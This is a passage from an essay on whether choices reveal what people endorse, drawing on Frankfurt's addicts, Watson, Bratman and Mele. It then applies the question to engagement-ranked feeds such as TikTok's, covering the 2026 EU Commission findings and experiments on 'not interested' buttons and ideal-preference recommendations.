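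Bernheim and Rangel try to do without the inner agent. They start from their second reason for trusting choices, that choices deserve respect as choices, and ask what follows when choices conflict. They first separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the decision, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. These are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that an outside evaluator does not treat as relevant. They say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

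At noon, Ines would choose to spend the evening cooking rather than watching cakes collapse, but at nine o'clock she chooses the cakes. Some would say the noon choice is the better guide because she made it away from temptation. Others would favour the nine o'clock choice because only then does she appreciate how enjoyable the cakes are. Bernheim and Rangel say this dispute cannot be settled from her choices. On their criterion, neither option ranks above the other, and anyone who wants to help her has to accept the ambiguity. But if she would choose either option over filing her tax return, both at noon and at nine, then both rank above filing it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice. For a person whose choices satisfy the usual axioms, their criterion gives the same results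 as ordinary revealed preference.

This is the best version of the proposal, because it keeps the deference to the person and drops the claim that every choice reveals a settled want. But it is hard to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and that the theory of preference provides no way to tell these apart. Anyone who sets aside choices made under addiction has already judged that addiction distorts choices. *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (Kolmar, 2026) goes further, arguing that no method of inferring welfare from behaviour, including the behavioural versions, can be neutral about what people ought to care about. Even dividing the world into options requires a judgement about which differences matter.

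Bernheim and Rangel concede that analysts will draw the line in different places, but they count showing exactly where the analysts disagree as a merit of their framework. They also let an analyst disregard some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated, as long as the analyst can justify the exclusion. This is reasonable for an economist advising a government, who can compare choices from many settings and defend each exclusion in public.

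A platform is in a worse position because it mostly sees people in a setting it designed. The cooking app's log contains only what Ines did while the next video was already starting. In that log she hardly ever leaves a video of a falling cake for a recipe, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion finds almost no conflict and ranks the cake videos above the recipes. The conflict appears only when someone also counts what she chose at noon, or what she does on an evening when videos don't start until she presses play.

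## Three addicts who behave alike

If the cooking app waited for Ines to press play, its log would be better evidence of what she chooses, but it still would not show whether she approves of wanting to watch. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made that question central to the theory of free will in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Gary Watson reprinted the essay alongside his own reply in *Free Will* (1982).

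Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand her patients, but be quite sure that she does not want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. The doctor has no such volition, because she does not want her craving to make her take the drug.

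Frankfurt then describes three men with the same addiction, none of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to be moved by the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third man, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, and may feel some aversion to it, but he does not care which desire moves him.

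On Frankfurt's view, the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. The willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would win whether he liked it or not, but he takes the drug of his own free will because he has made the craving his own. The wanton neither wants the will he has nor wants to be without it. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017) defends Frankfurt's verdicts on the first two men. Neither controls what he does, but they differ in whether the action expresses his self.

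### What the drug-taking shows

Suppose a company wants to give each man what he really chooses, but it only knows when he takes the drug and how much. The three records are identical, because each man always acts on his craving. Any method that uses only these records must therefore reach the same conclusion about all three men. It will be wrong about the unwilling addict if it concludes that the choice is the man's own, and wrong about the willing addict if it concludes that it isn't.

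The company could report a probability instead. Perhaps 60 per cent of people with such records are content with their habit, but the company would give the same figure for the man who loves his addiction and the man who hates it. Another ten years of records would not help, since the two men's records would be identical for those years too.

This problem is separate from the noise in people's choices, which makes it hard to tell how much they value what they choose. If the company overcame that noise and could measure the strength of every first-order desire, it could pick out the willing addict, provided he had no wish to refrain. But it still could not tell the unwilling addict from a wanton who felt the same craving and the same aversion, because these two differ only in whether they care which desire they act on.

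The argument has two premises, that the records are the same and that the right answers differ. There are serious objections to both.

### Speech, locks and attempts to quit

An economist might reply that the men do not behave alike. The unwilling addict tells his friends that he wants to stop, signs up at a clinic and gives his sister the key to his savings. These actions are behaviour too, and an observer who recorded them would soon suspect that the unwilling addict differs from the other two.

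The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that behaviour can never reveal what a person endorses, but anyone who makes it must concede that choices alone are not enough. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the example of a smoker lighting up. Nobody can tell from watching him whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack. Brown uses the example to illustrate Amartya Sen's argument that observers can't infer people's preferences from their actions alone and also need sources such as introspection and discussion. A system that listens to what the smoker says about his smoking is already using more than his choices.

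Whether the extra data help also depends on what the system predicts. If it predicts drug-taking, the sentence "I hate this" doesn't help, because the men who say it take the drug as often as the men who don't. The sentence helps only if the system treats it as a report of what the man stands by, and so as a possible reason to stop supplying him.

Attempts to quit need interpretation too. An addict may enrol at a clinic to satisfy a court. He may also flush his supply out of guilt that he thinks is baseless. Watson describes a similar case, in which a man's upbringing has left him with an aversion to divorce that he no longer thinks is justified. And a wanton may flush his supply because his aversion to the drug happens to be stronger than his craving that morning.

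A commitment device, an arrangement that makes a later choice harder or impossible, is better evidence because setting it up takes effort. It shows that a person expected to want something later and wanted to stop himself from getting it. But Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, manages himself successfully without governing himself while they sing. His request for the ropes shows what he wanted when he made it, but we can't tell from his staying on the ship what he wants once the singing starts. Similarly, if Ines sets a lock that closes the cooking app at nine, the empty log after nine is no evidence that she has lost interest in cakes.

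Speech and effort can therefore make one interpretation much more likely than another, and people judge their friends on such evidence every day. But anyone who uses this evidence needs some idea of what makes a choice the person's own, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Values, plans, reasons and history

Watson agrees with Frankfurt that a person's own motives can obstruct him, but he thinks people mostly ask what is worth doing, and rarely which of their desires should win. He therefore contrasts desires with values, which are the aims and principles someone would calmly and honestly say make up a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any value in doing so. For Watson, an action is unfree when such a desire moves someone independently of his judgement.

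The unwilling addict is in that position, but the willing addict is not if he thinks the drug is worth taking. He might not, because Frankfurt allows second-order volitions to be capricious. A man who enjoyed being driven by a craving he considered worthless would take the drug of his own free will on Frankfurt's account, but not on Watson's. A wanton with no views about what is worth doing would resemble an animal, whose motives all come from appetite and passion. Watson admits that his distinction is hard to draw in behavioural terms, because valuing something partly means being disposed to try to get it.

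The philosopher Michael Bratman looks instead to a person's plans and policies. In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), he proposes that someone identifies with a desire when he decides to treat it as giving him a reason, and does so. The unwilling addict has decided not to treat his craving as a reason, but it moves him anyway. The willing addict treats his as a reason, and the wanton has no policy on the matter. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, objects that an unwilling addict can also form stable intentions. He might save money on Monday, arrange to meet his dealer on Thursday and keep the appointment, hating all of it. So planning alone does not make a choice one's own. Bratman can reply that a plan to get the drug is different from a policy of treating the craving as a reason.

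The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls these three accounts "coherentist" because they all require agreement between what moves a person and some state that represents his point of view. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose main subject is moral responsibility, ask instead whether the process that moves a person would respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons. An irresistible craving would not, so on this account none of the three men governs himself, although the willing addict might if his own reasoning produced the action and the craving, though present, did not.

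That result threatens the second premise of the argument from identical behaviour, because it would then be right to give the same answer for all three men. But adding a fourth man restores the argument. He has no addiction, takes the same doses at the same times because he enjoys them, and would stop tomorrow if his doctor warned him about his liver. His record is identical to the other men's, but he makes his own choice. An experimenter could identify him by giving him a good reason to stop, so this account is the easiest to test on behaviour.

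Real addicts may fall between the fourth man and the first three. *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making* describes a model in which addicts choose to take drugs, sometimes after deliberating, and respond to reasons for taking them. Their reasons against taking drugs may have no effect if those reasons stay in the background of their attention when they choose. If this is right, an addict's responsiveness to reasons is partly a matter of degree.

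Other philosophers think it also matters how a person came to have the desire. Gerald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that identifying with one's desires is not enough, because someone else might have produced the identification by manipulation or deceit. He called the further requirement procedural independence. The test in John Christman's 1991 account is whether the person resisted the way his desire developed, or would have resisted if he had paid attention to it. The account also requires that nothing was impairing his ability to reflect. On both accounts, the willing addict's choice is his own only if he came to approve of it in an acceptable way. The two accounts may give different results for the wanton, who identifies with nothing but might not have minded becoming an addict if he had thought about it.

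| What makes the choice his own | Unwilling addict | Willing addict | Wanton |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants this desire to move him | No | Yes | No |
| It follows from his values | No | Yes, if he thinks the drug worth taking | No, if he has no values |
| His policies treat the desire as a reason | No | Yes, if he has such a policy | No |
| What moves him responds to reasons | No | No, unless his own reasoning moves him | No |
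| The desire has an acceptable history | Probably not | Depends on how he came to approve | Disputed |

### Why approval should settle anything

Watson's main objection to Frankfurt is that second-order volitions are just more desires. Someone who can be indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins can also be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins. Adding a third-order desire only moves the problem up a level, and the same is true of every higher order.

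Frankfurt had anticipated this objection. He holds that someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has made a decisive commitment, which leaves no further question about what he wants to want. Watson replies that this answer is either arbitrary or an admission that commitment matters and the ranking of desires does not. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, without considering their desires.

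Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to answer the objection. In one of them, Frankfurt compares a person reflecting on his desires to someone checking a sum. Stopping is not arbitrary once the person is confident that further checks would give the same answer. But people can make decisions without identifying with them, so Frankfurt later replaced decision with satisfaction, which he described as having no interest in changing one's desires. This may end the regress, but Rostbøll objects that it makes the free person look very much like the wanton, who has no interest in changing his desires either. We also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

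Watson's account handles the regress better. A person can reject some of his values only on the basis of others, so he cannot step back from all of them at once and ask whether any are his. Bratman (2000), in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, instead appeals to the fact that people persist through time and see themselves as agents who begin, develop and complete projects. A policy that has organised someone's conduct for years has a better claim to represent him than a wish he formed this morning. Neither answer shows that a person's values or policies are free from someone else's control.

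### Implanted values

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated that problem with a case about two academics. Ann works extremely hard because, after years of thinking about her life, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, and works less. Their dean wants more from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks it over and approves of her devotion.

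Beth now matches Ann in her desires, values and policies, so an account based only on these must treat the two women alike. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) observe that defenders of such accounts usually accept this consequence. Frankfurt accepted something close to it in 1971, when he wrote that if someone deliberately turns another man into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who switch on a light at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning it on. Watson is less comfortable with this consequence. He concedes that the citizens of *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that succeed in moving them, and that the problem also applies to his own account.

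Responsiveness to reasons does not solve the problem either, because Beth may respond to reasons as well as Ann does. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the process must be the person's own, which depends partly on its history. Mele concludes that Beth's new devotion is not autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life and left her unable to give up what they had instilled.

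That seems right, but it is hard to say whose objection counts. Beth would have fought the change the day before it happened, but the day after, she is glad of it. Christman can discount her gladness because the brainwashers shaped the reflection behind it. But parents and teachers also shape how people reflect, long before anyone can object. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that accounts of this kind struggle to find a non-arbitrary way to separate influences that destroy autonomy from ordinary causes.

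One difference is that Beth already had values and could have used them to judge the proposed change, but the dean acted without her knowledge. A small child has no such settled view. This difference explains what is wrong in Beth's case, but it doesn't settle what to think of a taste that grows over months, while the person has hundreds of chances to object and never thinks to.

### Tea, biscuits and second thoughts

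When Ines puts the kettle on, she probably has no view about whether her desire for tea should move her to act. If a choice is her own only when she has such a view, then making tea is not her own choice, and neither is most of what she does before breakfast. Saying that her choices on a video feed fail the same test would then be a weak criticism of the feed.

Frankfurt can reply that second-order volitions need not involve any deliberation. Some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without effort or forethought. One could also say that a choice is a person's own if she would approve of it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records disagreement over whether the right relation between a person and her motives must actually hold or need only hold in suitable circumstances. The hypothetical version can count choosing tea as her own choice, but the verdict then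 depends on when someone asks her and what they say. Watson's account explains the tea case more easily, because people often value satisfying an appetite when they have it, and would think it a loss never to feel hungry again.

Watson admits that his distinction between values and desires does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. Someone who eats a second biscuit against her own judgement acts on a desire that conflicts with her values, just as the unwilling addict does. Withdrawal is a further complication, because Watson allows that a desire can give someone a reason to get rid of it, by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. An unwilling addict who faces a night of withdrawal before a job interview might judge that one dose is the best thing to do, and taking it would then follow from his values even though his addiction does not.

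Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who thinks that neither value outweighs the other. If the student decides to stay and later decides to fight, each decision may be fully his, but Bratman holds that the switch makes him less self-governing over time. Bratman makes an exception when new information gives someone conclusive reason to change. Even so, it seems harsh to say that the student governs himself less well because he reopened a question that argument had never settled.

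The best response is to accept that ownership comes in degrees. Watson thinks human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less". Eating the biscuit and taking the drug may both conflict with what a person values, but the biscuit-eater would probably have stopped if given a good reason, and the addict would not. Responsiveness to reasons explains this difference, which Watson's account misses. His account still helps by explaining why someone can be responsive to reasons and yet regret what she did.

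### Recommendations and authenticity

Brown applies this debate to the software that ranks social media feeds. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, so a person can be more authentic in one respect than in another. He discusses two of these dimensions, volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment is Frankfurt's condition that people act on desires they endorse. Self-understanding is knowing what those endorsed desires are, or learning enough about oneself to form good ones. Brown's example is a lawyer who took up the law to please her parents and would rather paint. To live authentically, she has to see that this is why she is unhappy and then do something about it.

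Feeds threaten alignment, Brown argues, because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about what people endorse. Suppose someone skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught his eye although he thinks such videos a waste of time. He may have watched it because he hated it, or he may not have watched it at all because his wife was talking to him. The system receives the same twelve seconds in every case. Brown reproduces a simplified version of the score that a platform might give each item, in which P is a predicted probability:

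Value = P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The last three terms are a form of quality control, so the platform does not maximise engagement alone. But if Ines starts to wish she did not want cake videos, nothing in the formula changes until she behaves differently.

Brown concludes that recommender systems produce misalignment "by design", but the premises support only a weaker claim. They show that a system relying on signals from users' behavior cannot distinguish the desires users endorse from the ones they reject, which is also the argument from the three addicts. How often it serves rejected desires has to be measured, and experiments on self-control provide relevant evidence. If most people endorsed most of what attracted their attention, the same system would serve them fairly well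 by luck.

The same systems can also help people understand themselves. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, whose feed fills with content for LGBTQ+ people. Hao begins to wonder how much this side of himself matters to him, and decides to explore it. Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music about women who love women.

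The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned against relying on algorithms to learn what we think and feel. His example is a wristband that infers from a person's tone of voice that he is angry. Someone who simply believed the wristband would be accepting a generalisation about people like him instead of making up his own mind. Brown replies that Hao and House did not defer in this way, because they answered for themselves the question that the recommendations prompted.

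Opacity is a greater danger. Another of Brown's imagined users, Farah, is a progressive Muslim whose feed shows her content for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the content because of the part of London where she lives, but she infers that she still behaves like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives to correct this. Farah endorses her decision, and it fits her values, so nothing is wrong with it on the coherentist accounts, even though she is trying to overcome a part of herself that does not exist. This is a good reason to treat self-understanding as a separate requirement, and to want systems that explain how other users are "similar".

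Brown also wants users to have more control, through surveys, a choice of ranking services from other companies, or a recommender they can talk to. Many users ignore the controls they already have, although bolder versions might work better. More control could also make discovery less likely, because a listener whose service played only what she asked for might never have come across the playlist that made House think. Brown proposes that the system point out the pattern it has found and ask whether the user wants more of the same.

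The timing of such a question matters. Watson observes that some desires temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that she thinks what she wants is worthwhile only while she wants it. If the app asks Ines whether she wants more collapsing cakes while she is watching one collapse, her answer may be no better evidence of what she endorses than another minute of viewing. The app would do better to ask her at lunchtime and again a week later.

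## TikTok's For You feed and experiments on engagement ranking

Most feeds are ranked without asking users what they want to see. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021) describes recommender systems as relying on "what users do" and largely neglecting "what users say". In November 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, objected to this practice at TikTok, the short-video app. It wants TikTok to give less weight to how long people watch and more to what they say they want to see. Whether this would serve users better is partly an empirical question, and several experiments bear on it.

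### How a feed ranks by predicted engagement

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, plays one video after another, each chosen for the individual user. Older social networks started with the people a user chose to follow, but TikTok can start with almost no information about a new user because it draws inferences from the first videos they watch or skip.

The app logs what the user does with each video, such as how long she watches and whether she likes it, comments or shares. A model trained on such logs estimates how likely she is to do each of these things with each video the app might show next. Twitter's software in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). According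 to reports from December 2021, TikTok predicted how long a user would watch and whether she would like the video or comment. The app multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the video with the highest total. It logs what the user does next and repeats the process.

Suppose Ines's cooking app adds the chance that she will like a video, three times the chance that she will comment, and a tenth of the number of seconds it expects her to watch:

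| | Soup recipe | Falling cake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected viewing (seconds) | 12 | 25 |
| Score | 1.33 | 2.57 |
| Score with no weight on viewing time | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The app shows her the cake. If the engineers set the weight on viewing time to zero, it would show her the soup, even though its predictions about her would be the same. So the weights matter as much as the predictions, and by setting them the company decides how far to treat watching as a request.

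The app's choice of videos also affects its later estimates. If Ines watches the cake video for 40 seconds, the app raises its estimate for the next cake video. Its estimate for soup videos stays the same because it didn't show her one.

TikTok's For You feed quickly fills with what an account watches. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the TikTok app on simulated phones with accounts controlled by their software. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting the figures were 89 and 3, and for fitness 76 and 3. TikTok has advised people who want a better feed to "simply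 use and enjoy the app", which assumes that people enjoy the app when they use it.

### The Commission's findings

The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess how the design of their services, including their recommender systems, contributes to certain risks, among them risks to users' well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Both duties apply regardless of what users agreed to, so TikTok cannot answer the Commission by pointing to its terms of service.

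The European Commission first applied these duties to the app's design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It argued that these features constantly reward people with new content, which feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts users' brains into "autopilot mode". It also said TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission thought that the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender.

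If the charge of autopilot is right, a person who scrolls for an hour has not used practical reasoning to judge at each step that the next video is worth her time, and the hour is weak evidence that she would judge it so. The Commission based its view on TikTok's internal documents and data, a review of published research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that such features can produce compulsive use. It does not show how much of the time people spend on TikTok is compulsive, which anyone interpreting the viewing log would need to know.

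The November findings go further because they concern the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission described the loop set out above and said it can be harmful when the repeated content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. It called the result a rabbit hole. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports officials as saying that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before.

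The investigators deliberately excluded videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's own rules. They looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", where a single video may be harmless but, in their view, hundreds in a row are harmful. The case is therefore about ranking, because deleting any one video would not solve the problem. Over two and a half years they obtained internal documents and data, and they analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them, and said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

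An investigator's secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how often a test account ended up in a rabbit hole or what activity it took to get there. Some evidence is public. Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, ran its own tests, and Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, recounts that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some touching on suicide, in under an hour.

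The Commission objects that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's software counts this as positive interest and recommends more. According to the full press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), pressing "not interested" may change the feed little, because the software gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make user controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

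The second of those changes is the move from the fourth row to the fifth in the table above. It would leave likes and comments in place, which are hard to classify. Kaplan and colleagues count a like as an explicit signal because the user gives it on purpose, whereas Milli and colleagues count it as engagement. A person who likes a video about skipping meals has told TikTok something, but perhaps only that the video moved her. The Commission's account of the rabbit hole includes likes, so removing viewing time would weaken the loop but not end it.

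TikTok disputes all of this. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it told reporters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

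Yet TikTok has conceded part of the premise. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the risk assessment that TikTok filed for 2025. In that assessment, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and that repeatedly watching videos on the same theme may harm well-being even if every video obeys the rules. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", which means spacing out videos on certain themes, but the assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok lowers its estimate of the risk from medium-high to medium after accounting for its safeguards. Isola rightly objects that TikTok supports the lower estimate partly with counts of videos it removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so those counts don't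 indicate whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the safeguards work, which TikTok has the data to show.

Both sets of findings were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, but it had not formally responded to the November findings when Dittmer's article appeared on 16 November. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company ByteDance publishes that figure. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, 6 per cent of which would be about $11 billion.

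The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, that would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based on engagement signals alone. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The act was still a proposal in mid-November. The provision's effect would depend heavily on how the final text treats "alone" or its equivalent. The simplified platform formula that Brown reproduces already subtracts points for clickbait and fake accounts, so a company could argue that it never relied on engagement alone.

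The law firm Slaughter and May questions whether the Commission may legitimately force a platform to redesign itself when the first effect could be to destroy the platform's value to creators and advertisers. It also asks what the Commission would have to prove before doing so. Dittmer supports the action but complains that the Act leaves regulators to prove non-compliance without itself setting clear standards first. She wants binding design rules under which feeds would, by default, be based on preferences that users have expressly signalled.

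### Rejecting a topic and then watching it again

Kaplan and colleagues tested the claim about the "not interested" button, which is the easiest part of the Commission's case to test from outside. They copied an account's history by replaying its network messages from a new account, and they could not statistically distinguish the copies' feeds from the original's. This let them give several accounts the same viewing history and observe what happened when they used each one differently.

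The experiment began with accounts that had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next videos in the feed for copies of these accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16 per cent for copies that skipped every one, and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked each one "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in the feed of an account with no history.

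The simplest form of the Commission's claim looks wrong. In Kaplan and colleagues' procedure, an account using the button watched the video before rejecting it. TikTok's software received both viewing time and an explicit refusal for the same video, and the refusal had more effect.

But the effect did not always last. The researchers ran the experiment fifteen times, five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. After 200 videos of rejecting a topic, one copy of the account kept rejecting it while the other started watching again. When the accounts had used the button, the copy that stopped pressing it soon received significantly more videos on the topic than the copy that continued in five of the fifteen runs. When the accounts had only skipped videos, this happened in eleven. Officials told Martin that tapping the button "stops working after a while", and these results fit a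 version of that remark: the button works well while someone keeps pressing it, but TikTok does not reliably treat her earlier presses as a standing instruction.

A medical refusal stands until the patient says otherwise, and a surgeon may not treat it as withdrawn because she failed to pull her arm away. If pressing "not interested" is a refusal of that kind, watching one more video about weight loss does not cancel it. But people also change their minds about topics like cooking, and most would find it tiresome to give formal notice each time. The company cannot tell from the log whether someone has regained an interest or slipped. These two users resemble the willing and unwilling addicts, except that the one who slipped told the company 200 videos ago what she wanted. A sensible rule would let topics like cooking return by themselves but ask the user before bringing back topics like dieting,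 though someone would have to decide which topics require asking.

Most of the test's limits favour the Commission. The simulated accounts rejected every video on the topic, which few people would do. TikTok hides the button in the "share" menu or behind a long press on the video. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports that, of 300 American adults surveyed who use YouTube, 44 per cent did not know the site had a similar button. Kaplan and colleagues did not test videos about sadness, where the Commission thinks the harm is greatest. They also point out that a drop can be statistically significant and still fall short of what a user expects. For example, someone recovering from an eating disorder who asks to see no more diet videos may reasonably think that even a few are too many.

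### How far engagement departs from what people want

The Commission's larger premise is that the time users spend watching is a poor sign that they want more. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how this could be true, but finding out how often it is true requires measurement.

In one of the more careful experiments on engagement ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Recruitment ran for two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

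Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average, so this is a very small difference. But they rated the political tweets Twitter had picked 0.18 of a standard deviation lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, and left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

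Both sides can cite this result. If engagement were generally a bad guide to what people want, ranking by it should have done worse than no ranking, and overall it did not. But Twitter used a model that predicted ten kinds of behaviour, and users rated the result barely better than a chronological list. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking made people spend longer on the site, so the extra time reflected little or no extra satisfaction. The audit covers one platform's software in early 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, so its figures should not be applied to TikTok in 2026. On TikTok too, though, the size of the gap between engagement and what people want probably depends on the subject. People seem to want most of what holds their attention when it is about cooking or football, and less of it when it makes them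 angry.

More recent work on news has had similar results. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared feeds that young adults had arranged for themselves with a feed that maximised engagement. On a measure of agreement between rankings that gives most weight to the top places, the young adults' feeds agreed with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. A random order is unrelated to engagement, so the young adults must to some extent have been choosing against it. The contrast was sharpest at the top, where the engagement feed put engaging items ahead of trustworthy ones.

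None of this shows that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos, and for politics on YouTube, one experiment suggested the opposite. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) compared what real users watched with what automated accounts received when they followed only YouTube's recommendations. For highly partisan users, the recommendations were more moderate than what those users would otherwise have watched. Milli and colleagues cite other studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that they were looking for such content. A recommender that moves partisans towards the centre may still move an unhappy teenager towards sad videos, since the political effect relies on mainstream political videos being popular. But the result is a reason not to assume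 that an engagement-based feed always leads to more extreme versions of whatever a person watched last.

Surveys also don't explain why people watch what they say they don't want. One explanation is weak self-control. In a 2020 experiment with American smartphone users, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much social media use it accounts for. They paid some participants to cut down on social media for a few weeks, and gave some a way to set daily limits on their own phones. People who had been paid went on using social media less after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is habit-forming. People who could set limits did so without being paid, and used their phones less. People with no self-control problem have little reason to restrict their future use. The economists estimated from these results that self-control problems account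 for a substantial minority of social media use.

If the estimate is roughly right, a substantial minority of viewing time comes from people doing something they would not choose on reflection, so a platform that treats every minute as evidence of what users want is making a serious error. But most viewing time does not come from that source. A platform that ignored viewing time altogether would lose a signal that is right more often than wrong, at least for the average user, though the Commission is concerned with people who are not average.

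### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct test that gave some people news articles they were inclined to read and gave others articles they would like to be inclined to read. First, 898 people rated each of 52 posts on how much they actually wanted to read the article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both scores for a new person from her reactions to other posts.

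In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and each then received one recommended article. This was either a random article, the one a model predicted the person would most actually want to read, or the one a second model predicted the person would most ideally want to read. The models often agreed. The interesting cases are the 2,504 people for whom they chose different articles. For example, one model might choose personal finance tips and the other a story about a paternity scandal.

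| | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
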